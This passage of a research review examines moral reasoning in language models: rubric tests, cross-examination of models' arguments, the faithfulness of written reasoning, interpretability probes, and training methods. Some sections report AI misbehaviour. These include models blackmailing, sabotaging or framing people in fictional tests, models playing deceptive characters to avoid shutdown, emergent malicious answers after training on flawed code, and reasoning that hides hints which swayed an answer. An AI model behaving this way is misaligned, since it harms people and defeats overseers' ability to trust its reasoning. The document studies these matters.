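Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers were writing marking schemes, which list everything worth mentioning, whereas the models were writing answers, and a good answer is selective. They therefore asked models to write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, and a judge model checked which of the philosophers' points appeared in each one.

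| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score of the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three frontier models seldom missed what a philosopher had noticed, but the four small models, with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, seldom missed it either. Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

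Perhaps what matters in a dilemma is discussed so often in writing that even a weak model learns it. The small models' lists of considerations scored only about 3 points below the frontier models' lists, but their ordinary answers scored about 15 points lower, which supports this explanation. If so, the small models can list the considerations but fail to bring them into an answer.

The judge may also have been too lenient. It only had to find one item among 20 or more that made the same point, and a broad item about the effects on everyone involved can match many different points. When Zhu and Lazar used software that compares sentences by similarity of meaning, 46.5 percent of the philosophers' considerations had no close match in the models' lists. That measure is probably too strict, because it is sensitive to wording. A simple control would be to give the judge a model's list for a different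 dilemma. If it still found half of the philosophers' points there, the 89 percent would mean much less.

Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. Nearly half of the models' extra points concern how to conduct an analysis, such as presenting both sides or separating facts from assumptions. Only 15 percent are mainly about consequences, harms or benefits, compared with 36 percent of the philosophers'. In one dilemma, a music journalist has to decide whether to write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations. Only the philosophers' scheme includes the points that the other band members may be blameless and that someone else may write the piece anyway. Only GPT-5.4's includes the points that the investigation is unfinished, that a lifelong fan may be biased, and that the journalist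 could consult an editor. These are sensible points, but the last would apply to almost any difficult newspaper story.

Zhu and Lazar also complain that the philosophers broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should cover what most good answers would include, not one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44 percent of 11,450 criteria as too narrow. After models rewrote them, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent. But GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three judge models, and in a sample only 23.8 percent of the philosophers' criteria were judged too narrow by all three.

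The complaint is partly right. In a case about refusing medication, one criterion required an answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring one's therapist, which a good answer could easily leave out. But the rewritten criterion requires only that an answer address the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating, which nearly any answer would do. With the new criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test hardly distinguishes them any more. The rewriting may also be circular, since language models judged what most good answers would include, and they may treat a point as standard because models usually make it.

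An answer scores well on both versions mainly by mentioning the right things. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that such schemes cannot show whether a recommendation follows from the considerations listed before it.

### Cross-examining a model

One way to test an argument is to question it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses a catalogue of common argument patterns, by the philosopher Douglas Walton and others, with critical questions for each. If a model says that Heinz should steal the drug because the theft would save his wife, it is arguing from consequences, so it should be able to say how likely the theft is to save her and what else might follow from it.

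Their protocol has four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict on a dilemma, along with its reasoning beforehand and its justification afterwards.
2. A judge model identifies the main pattern of argument and fits the standard questions to the case.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models rate whether the claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and whether the defence as a whole answers the challenge.

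This test put 200 dilemmas without an obvious right answer to nine models. In 18.2 percent of 6,778 ratings, the defence failed on at least one count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of the failures. The last column of the table repeats the same nine models' average coherence scores from the three simulated jobs in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*.

| Model | Ratings with a failure | Average quality of defence | Coherence in the simulated jobs |
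|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Large | 12.8% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Of the nine models, GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts best but acted least coherently. Across all nine, the rank correlation between quality of defence and coherence is almost exactly zero. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a model can evidently defend its verdicts well without following a consistent policy.

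Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, on these dilemmas, the models are not the crudest kind of imitator, whose arguments would fail as soon as someone challenged a step. That seems right, but a better imitator's arguments might hold up. Barristers and school debaters regularly defend positions they did not choose. Researchers could have each model defend the opposite of its own verdict under the same questioning. If it did just as well, the protocol would be measuring skill at debate.

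The failures are hard to interpret too. In only 2.1 percent of the ratings had a model contradicted itself or abandoned its original argument. Much more often it qualified a claim after someone questioned it, and weak defences contained more words such as "may" and "might". A person who is asked whether the drug really works, and replies that the theft is justified only if it does, has arguably improved the argument. Henselmans and colleagues accept that such concessions are legitimate when a model has to justify itself to someone affected by its decision. Claude's high failure rate may therefore partly reflect a willingness to concede. (The two judges agreed on 89.6 percent of the pass or fail ratings. Since most defences passed, judges who failed the same share of them at random would have agreed on about 70 percent.)

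### Good prose and good reasons

Readers may also mistake good prose for good reasoning. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed people ten pairs of answers about why certain acts are wrong or acceptable. One answer in each pair came from undergraduates and the other from ChatGPT running GPT-4. People rated the model's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent, although they could tell the two apart. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, reports that about 70 percent said word choice had given the model away, and the same share mentioned length.

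A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to the model's style. This is plausible, since few undergraduates write as smoothly as a chatbot. If style does explain the ratings, they are better evidence about the prose than about the reasons. Participants in *A moral Turing test* also favoured models' justifications in the more complex scenarios, but they agreed more with a justification when they thought a human had written it.

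De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues provide experimental evidence that a model can learn to make better-sounding arguments without improving its judgment. The small model they rewarded for argument quality learned to use "must" and "should" more and "because" less. The share of indirect answers in its advice on everyday problems fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent. Yet its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable from five options also fell, from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. When the researchers presented disputes from both sides, it still agreed with whoever was telling the story in about 44 percent of cases. The judge used in training rated arguments much as people do, so a reward based on people's own preferences might well have had similar results.

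### Reasons before and after the verdict

A sound reason is a faithful explanation of a verdict only if it played a part in reaching it. If a model's reasons come from the process that produces its verdict, the order in which it gives the two should matter little. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested this with 640 dilemmas about which of two people or groups a self-driving car should save. They prompted models either to reason and then decide or to decide and then explain.

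A judge model classified the reasons as consequentialist (about outcomes, such as how many people survive) or deontological (about duties and rules, such as treating everyone equally). On a scale from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist), the reasons averaged 0.05 when they came before the verdict and 0.23 when they came after it. They therefore shifted from nearly balanced to mildly consequentialist, although Samway and colleagues describe the pattern as deontological reasoning followed by consequentialist explanation.

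The two prompts also led to different verdicts. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger one 79 percent of the time if they reasoned first and 64 percent if they decided first. So some explanations differ because they defend different choices. A model that has already saved one doctor instead of five criminals will probably have to mention how useful doctors are, which counts as a consequentialist reason.

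Samway and colleagues changed the order of reasoning and deciding, so given the 15-point difference, writing the reasons first must have affected the verdicts. This alone doesn't show that the verdicts depended on which reasons the models wrote. But the kinds of reason a model gave beforehand were more closely related to its choices than the kinds it gave afterwards, as one would expect if the earlier reasons had some influence.

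Henselmans and colleagues could compare reasons for the same verdict, because each response contained both reasoning and a justification. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 percent of the reasoning and 16 percent of the justifications. They call this shift rhetorical recoding, and suggest that models restate a judgment in whatever terms are easiest to defend in a short answer. Since the verdict is the same, different verdicts cannot explain the shift, though they might explain the one in Samway and colleagues' study.

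The main pattern of argument differed between a model's reasoning and its justification in 20 to 42 percent of the dilemmas, depending on the model. A difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented its justification, since a person who weighs four considerations may report only the most persuasive one. The single judge that classified the arguments may also have been inconsistent. However, most of the arguments followed one pattern, in which the speaker weighs actions against values, so two unrelated texts would match about half the time by chance. Llama 3.3's reasoning and justification matched in only 58 percent of dilemmas, not far above chance, so its reasoning is a poor guide to its justification.

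The reasoning also held up slightly better under questioning than the justification did in all eight models whose reasoning, or a summary of it, was readable. However, the models had both texts when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending the justification.

### Changing theories midway

A model may also change its grounds before it reaches a verdict. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason about 1,200 everyday cases in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five moral theories according to how much the step drew on each. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55.4 to 57.7 percent of the time, depending on the model, and it stayed the same through all four steps in only 16.4 to 17.8 percent of the sequences.

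These figures are weak evidence that the models use whatever argument is at hand, because the leading theory at each step averaged only 24 to 29 points, when an even split would give each theory 20. If Kantian duty leads utilitarianism by 26 points to 25 at one step and trails by the same margin at the next, that counts as a complete change of theory. The changes were not random either. If the leading theory were drawn at random from the five at each step, it would change 80 percent of the time, and fewer than 1 percent of the sequences would keep the same one throughout.

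The prompt also encouraged some of the switching. Its third step was to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and at that step utilitarian reasons became the most common in all three models.

Switching between theories may even help. In a separate experiment with six models, accuracy on moral questions fell from 60.8 to 53.4 percent when the models had to stick to one theory in their step-by-step reasoning. Human annotators judged 94.4 percent of the switches they examined to be logically justified. A doctor deciding whether to break a confidence may reasonably consider her promise first and then the danger to others. This is consistent with Kohlberg's theory, because postconventional reasoning can draw on both rights and general welfare.

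Huang and colleagues did find one possible weakness. When they tried to talk models out of their judgments, the models changed or modified their position in 88.3 percent of attempts if their reasoning had switched theories, and in 68.3 percent if it had not. This test used only 40 pieces of reasoning. The 68.3 percent is probably more worrying, because models usually yielded even when their reasoning had stuck to one theory.

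### What the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test faithfulness directly by adding something that should not affect a model's answer, confirming that it does, and seeing whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

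Models with extended reasoning also often omit what changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent.

Another approach is to cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not need the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that the reasoning of more capable models was often less faithful by this measure. That may be partly because a capable model can reach many answers without writing anything down, but needs written steps for a long calculation. A verdict on Heinz needs no long calculation, so written reasoning is likely to be a weaker guide to how the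 model reached its answer there than in mathematics.

Outsiders often cannot read a model's full reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues received GPT-5.4's reasoning only in encrypted form, and Claude's and Gemini's only as summaries from the companies. They cite 2026 research by Panfilov and colleagues showing that such summaries can misrepresent the original reasoning. If a summary omits a consideration, that is therefore weak evidence that the model never used it.

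Existing moral tests could help measure the problem. The models Oh and Demberg tested often changed whom they saved when only the labels or the order of the options changed. Researchers could collect those dilemmas and ask the models to explain both verdicts. If a model cited the athlete's fitness in one version and the equal worth of all lives in the other, neither explanation would account for the change. The share of such cases would be a lower limit on how often a model's moral explanations leave out something that decided the verdict.

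### When people run out of reasons

People explain themselves badly too. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000), in *Moral Dumbfounding*, interviewed students about stories of acts that seem wrong but were written to be harmless. In the best-known story, a sister and brother, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

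Most of the students thought this was wrong. When an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out birth defects and emotional harm, the students dropped one reason and looked for another. Some finally said that they could not explain why it was wrong but still knew that it was. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and then search for reasons, mainly to persuade others.

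Critics reply that the students may have had good reasons that the interviewer refused to accept. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many people did not believe the story's assurance that no harm would come of it. Once the researchers took this into account, very few people were left without a reason. One can also condemn an act for its risks even if it turned out well, as most people do with a drunk driver who gets home safely. McHugh and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding*, still found people who admitted that they had no reason, but the number depended on the measure used.

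The critics have a strong case about Julie and Mark. The story is also a poor guide to moral judgment in general, because the same students were much better at supporting their judgments with reasons when Haidt and his colleagues gave them the Heinz dilemma. So dumbfounding is weaker evidence against Kohlberg's interviews than Haidt's general theory suggests, though Rest and colleagues' doubts about what interviewees can report remain.

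Other experiments on people are closer to the tests of models. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Cushman, Young and Hauser changed one feature of a case at a time, then asked people why they had judged two versions differently. Most could explain why they judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. Only about a third could adequately explain why they judged intended harm more harshly than harm that was a side effect, though this difference had affected their verdicts.

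In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of the moral opinions participants had just marked. More than two thirds of the participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for it. Those arguments can't have led them to their original answer, because the arguments supported the opposite one.

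People who went through every stage of childhood also justify their verdicts after the fact, so this habit does not distinguish models from humans and cannot by itself establish the ventriloquism hypothesis. Models and people may differ in how often they do it, but the existing studies can't show this, because a question with a planted hint is too different from a questionnaire with reversed answers. Researchers could test for a difference by giving models and people the same pairs of cases, finding out which features change their verdicts, and scoring both sets of explanations for whether they mention those features.

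People and models may differ more clearly in what they do when their reasons run out. Some of Haidt's students stopped arguing and admitted that they had no reasons left. When Henselmans and colleagues questioned models, the models typically qualified their claims and kept arguing. Researchers could give models Haidt's interview and count how often they change the verdict, repeat a reason that the story has ruled out, or concede that they cannot justify the verdict. A model that never conceded would be harder to assess than a dumbfounded student, because listeners would get no sign that its reasons had stopped supporting the verdict.

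## Moral structure inside the models and how training forms it

If a model's explanation leaves out the factor that decided its verdict, that factor must still be somewhere in the network. Kohlberg could only listen to children, but researchers can record the numbers a language model computes, change some of them and run the model again. Some developers also save copies of a model during training, so researchers can examine how it changed.

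### Finding a concept among the numbers

Each layer of a language model turns every word of the text into a list of numbers, called activations. In OLMo-2 1B, a small model from the research institute Ai2, each list has 2,048 numbers. A single number rarely stands for anything a person would recognize, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

A linear probe can find such patterns. Researchers label sentences as moral or neutral, run them through the model and record the activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the sentence "moral" if the total is high enough. Researchers adjust the weights until the probe gets as many labels right as possible. If it then labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about the distinction, but the model may never use that information.

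Steering tests whether a pattern affects the output. Researchers average the activations for texts about one concept, such as harm, and subtract the average for other texts. The result is a concept direction, v. They then add it to the model's activations, h, while the model works on something else:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers away from the concept. If a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for texts about harm and (2, 1) for other texts, the direction would be the difference between these averages, (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 would then turn activations of (1, 4) into (3, 4).

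### Kinds of moral concern

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have only been pretrained, and the other seven were the same models after post-training. They used Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Haidt and other psychologists, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The theory sorts concerns by subject, not by stage of moral development, so a boy who stays loyal to his gang to avoid a beating and a citizen who thinks only just governments deserve loyalty both fall under loyalty.

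For each concern, the researchers assembled about 200 short scenarios and calculated a direction. They used breaches of mere social convention as a control, following Turiel's social domain theory. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, ran them through the models without the labels, and measured how far each post's activations lay along each direction.

In all seven base models, posts about a concern tended to lie further along its direction than the conventional baseline did. Pretraining alone is therefore enough to produce these distinctions, though they were not sharp. For each of the 35 combinations of base model and concern, a post about the concern outscored the baseline more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The largest gap, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, was 0.71 standard deviations, or about 69 percent on the same measure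 if the scores follow bell curves. Yu and colleagues used the layer where the separation was greatest, so these figures are favourable.

Post-training changed the directions differently in different models. Care became more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, while all five concerns became less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. The directions also became more consistent in the two Llama models. In the smaller one, posts about moral concerns fell on the wrong side of the conventional baseline in 33 percent of layers before post-training and 4 percent after. In the larger one, the share fell from 25 to 3 percent. If post-training supplies the mature rhetoric, as Kasat and colleagues suspect, it does so in networks that already represent different moral subjects differently.

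Yu and colleagues next steered the models while they answered a questionnaire about what matters morally. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted in the expected direction, roughly in proportion to the steering strength. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower features. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, some of the features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Steering with only the ten features that best matched a concern usually moved the answers more than steering with the whole direction for that concern.

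Yu and colleagues conclude that because the models have structured moral representations, they do not merely mimic moral language. I don't think this follows, because a good mimic would need such structure too. An actor who plays both a priest and a union organizer has to distinguish sanctity from fairness, and making him dwell on purity would probably affect his lines.

Steering shows that the structure affects the output, but not that the model uses it as a reason. A model that agrees more strongly that compassion matters may only be producing more text about compassion. A reason has to make a difference in particular cases, so researchers could combine steering with altered cases. They would first check that a model's advice to Heinz depends on whether the drug works, then remove the care direction from the model's activations and run both versions again. If concern for the wife had produced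 the difference, the advice should now be much the same in both versions, though it should still respond to other facts, such as a promise Heinz had made to the druggist. If the advice still depended on whether the drug works, the direction might help the model talk about care without representing this reason, or something else in the network might represent it too.

### The first few thousand steps

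Ai2 has published copies of OLMo-2 1B saved every 1,000 steps during its early pretraining. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 of them, from step 0 to step 36,000. A thousand steps cover about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 35 years to read at an ordinary speed for eight hours a day.

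In one set of 240 sentence pairs, the two sentences differed by a morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes' average accuracy on these pairs was 76 percent by step 1,000. In another set of 200 pairs, the action stayed the same and only a milder word or two changed, with moral significance that depended on the rest of the sentence. In one pair, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. Average accuracy on this set passed 70 percent at about step 5,000, though the step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on which pairs the probe was trained on.

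| What the probe had to detect | Step at which accuracy reached 70% | Accuracy from counting words |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 86% |
| Words of praise or complaint | 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 5,000 | 63% |
| Faulty grammar | 6,000 | 59% |

The last column shows how well a program can sort the sentences by looking only at which words they contain. The easier this is, the earlier the probe succeeds. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the timing alone therefore can't show when a model starts to represent moral meaning rather than moral words.

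The transfer test is better evidence. The four types of contextual pairs vary the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. In the finished model, the probe was right 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.8 percent for a word-counting program. Training on "protect" and "humiliate" doesn't help a word counter classify "hungry" and "wealthy", so the probe must have found something more general than particular words.

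Pleasantness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the probe's transfer between types. A word counter treats any two words as different, but a network's activations also reflect that "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are more pleasant than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty". A probe that added up pleasantness would transfer quite well between some of the types. But it should fail on the bread example, because being wealthy is more pleasant than being hungry, and the actual probe was at least 80 percent accurate on every type. Repeating the test with averaged word meanings, which include pleasantness but ignore how the words combine, would show how much pleasantness contributes.

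In the earlier copies of the model, accuracy on the transfer test passed 70 percent by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82 percent by step 9,000. By this measure, the model learns context soon after it learns words. Step 5,000 is only about half a percent of the way through the 2.2 trillion tokens on which Ai2 trained the finished model.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, August 2026), a follow-up, looks at how the kinds of moral concern relate to one another. It adds liberty to the five that Yu and colleagues used and compares the directions of six probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. If the model had only a general signal for moral subjects, the average would be close to 1. It was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions such as tense and topic, so the moral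 directions are distinct but have something in common. This pattern formed between training steps 2,000 and 5,000, while the probes were still becoming more accurate.

Their common feature may be emotion. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are upsetting as well as moral, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiment did not separate the emotional content from the moral content. Testing sentences about upsetting events that are nobody's fault, such as floods and illnesses, would help separate them.

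Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson did not find these groups, but the test could hardly have confirmed them. Six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten.

The follow-up also includes dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The directions for the two concerns accounted for about 12 percent of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4 percent for pairs of unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict. That is possible, but much of it may instead reflect narrative style, because the dilemmas were short stories while the sentences about single concerns were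 plain statements.

### Why this is not Kohlberg's order

In the first few thousand training steps, researchers can detect simple moral words in the network's representation of a sentence before they can detect more complex moral meaning. This order is different from Kohlberg's stages, which describe what a person thinks makes an act right. Probes for praise and grammar follow the same pattern as the moral ones, detecting features that single words reveal before features that depend on several words at once, so the order seems to come from learning language rather than from moral development.

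The individual concerns don't appear in the order of Kohlberg's stages either. Respect for authority matters most at Stages 1 and 4, and liberty at Stage 5, yet probes could detect all six concerns by step 3,000. Reblitz-Richardson found no reliable order among them, since each test had only 16 sentences and the differences amounted to only one or two sentences. There was no sign of a long period in which the model could represent obedience but not fairness.

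Training also does not push a base model to abandon earlier stages of moral reasoning. Children come to rely on later kinds of reasons instead of earlier ones, but a base model has to predict what both a frightened child and a supreme court judge will say. If it became worse at Stage 2 reasoning as it learned Stage 5, its predictions would get worse.

Researchers could still look for Kohlberg's order more directly. They could write reasons for every stage in equally simple words, show two reasons from the same speaker to copies of a model saved at different points in training, and measure whether each copy assigns a higher probability to a third reason from the same stage than to one from another stage. If models passed this test for Stage 2 long before Stage 5, that would show that the stages differ in how hard they are to learn from text, but not that the model had ever been at Stage 2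 itself.

### Fables, slogans and Darwin

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the kind of moral text matters by fine-tuning the step-1,000 copy of OLMo-2 1B on three texts. The first was a collection of fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen. The second repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" in a few fixed patterns, and the third was writing by Charles Darwin, used as a non-moral control. Afterwards, probes for morally loaded words were about equally accurate in all three models (74, 75 and 75 percent).

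The difference appeared when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations. After adjusting for the size of the activations, the probes failed at a noise level of 1.37 in the model trained on slogans, and at 1.75 and 1.87 in the other two. The gap between the stories and the slogans is barely statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

Training on Darwin's writing left the moral distinctions about as robust as training on Aesop's fables did, so the fables' moral content can't explain why the slogans did worse. The likely cause is repetition, since the model had largely memorized the slogans. To test fairly whether stories teach morality better than rules, researchers would have to word the rules in as many different ways as a storyteller would. They would also have to test the model's judgments, because the noise test only measures how firmly the network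 encodes certain words.

### Straight to Stage 6

In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, Endo trained models to answer moral dilemmas at Stage 6, the highest of Kohlberg's stages, using 50 dilemmas with Stage 6 answers. Each model first learned to reproduce these answers and then to prefer them to its own earlier ones. Two reviewers trained in Kohlberg's scoring rated the models on 20 new dilemmas. Endo also gave the models 40 prompts to play a character who may deceive people, for example to gain power or avoid being shut down, and reviewers counted how often the models complied.

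| Model | Average stage before | Average stage after | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | Fell from 62.5% to 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 | 6.0 | Fell from 45% to 22.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1 | 5.6 | Still high, at 87.5% |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 | 5.8 | Still high, at 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | Rose from 22.5% to 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | Rose from 40% to 50% |

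Fifty examples were enough to bring even Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, close to Stage 6. This is about the best evidence so far that a model needs little training to produce a high stage score. The reviewers also placed GPT-4o lower before training (4.9 in English) than the judge models of Kasat and colleagues did (5.22). The dilemmas were different, but the gap fits the suspicion that judge models score fluent answers too high.

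The results on deception are less clear than Endo suggests. Endo says the Qwen models learned to use ethical language to justify deception, and some of their answers read that way, but the larger model's increase could easily be chance (p = 0.22). By the same test, even GPT-4o's improvement in English has a p-value of about 0.06, so only the Japanese result is clearly significant.

Endo also trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service and the other models with a method that changes far fewer of a network's parameters. The difference may therefore come from the training method rather than the models, as Endo recognizes. No model worked through the lower stages first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have helped.

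### Rewarding the choice as well as the words

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason according to one of three moral theories: utilitarianism (produce the most good), deontology (do your duty) or virtue ethics (act as a good person would). They had another model decide which of the two options in each dilemma each theory would recommend. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each theory on 119 dilemmas about which the theories disagreed, and tested it on 50 others.

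The copy earned 3 points for choosing the theory's option and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list of the theory's vocabulary, up to 2 points. A wrong choice could therefore score at most 1 point, while a right choice scored between 3 and 5. Because the training rewarded the copy for sounding like a utilitarian as well as for choosing like one, only its choices in new dilemmas are good evidence that it learned the theory.

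Training did change those choices, raising the score for utilitarian choices from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for deontological ones from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. These scores measure how strongly a model favours one theory over the others, so 0.964 does not mean that it made the utilitarian choice 96 percent of the time. An and Du report the best score from any point in training, and the deontological copy's score fell after peaking halfway through.

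A simpler rule might explain much of the improvement. If the published label counts are typical of the whole dataset, the utilitarian choice is the second option at least four times out of five when utilitarianism and deontology disagree. A copy that had learned to pick the second option would therefore look strongly utilitarian, and so might one that had learned to pick whichever option breaks a rule. Swapping the order of the options would expose the first shortcut, but exposing the second would require dilemmas in which keeping the rule also does the most good.

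### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic trains its models on explanations as well as examples of good conduct. It writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules for itself. This is close to what Hills means by understanding why something is wrong.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training a model to behave ethically. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and on average it did so 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 responses in which an AI resists the temptation in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the responses also reasoned about the AI's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

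The responses in this comparison differed in more than their reasons. To get better reasoning, the researchers had given the model that wrote the responses instructions such as to be transparent, firmly oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The better responses may therefore also have been more cautious or deferential. Researchers could test whether the reasons mattered by keeping the actions the same and replacing the reasons with equally long and earnest ones that don't support the actions. If training on these responses worked just as well, Claude would have been learning from their tone.

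Another dataset, in which a human user faces the dilemma and an AI gives advice, provides stronger evidence. Claude never has to resist temptation itself in these conversations, yet 3 million tokens of them reduced its misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of the most similar situations did. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misconduct rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Memorized verdicts do not easily explain why learning from other people's dilemmas changed how Claude acted in its own.

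Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories resembled the test. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Some of Claude's good conduct seems to depend on the character it is playing. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, though the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. A model that behaves well only as Claude has learned something about who it is supposed to be, but may not have learned why the conduct is good.

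Training on a narrow task can also make a model's conduct worse in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is further evidence that something more general links a model's moral verdicts. If models only stored separate verdicts for separate situations, training on code would not have changed the others. The link might be a grasp of why harming people is wrong, which the training reversed, or a stock character such as the villain, whom the model learned to play from a few of his habits.

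### Whether the order of training matters

None of these experiments put moral lessons in Kohlberg's order, and no published study appears to compare models that learned moral reasoning stage by stage with models that learned it all at once. The closest experiments vary the order of other material.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard and trained models on them in three rounds. On average across three models, harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of request fell by 13.6 percentage points, and attempts to trick the models into giving harmful answers succeeded 16.5 points less often. But a pair counted as easy if the model's own reply was already closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one, which is unrelated to moral stages. The method also changed the baseline model used in training after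 each round, so the order may not explain all of the improvement.

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, used much simpler tasks but examined how the order of training examples affects a network internally. Their small networks had to work out from examples whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string. All 100 networks learned both tasks when 90 percent of the early training examples involved copying the last symbol and the mix gradually became even. When the mix was even from the start, only 22 of 100 learned both, and the others mostly memorized their training examples.

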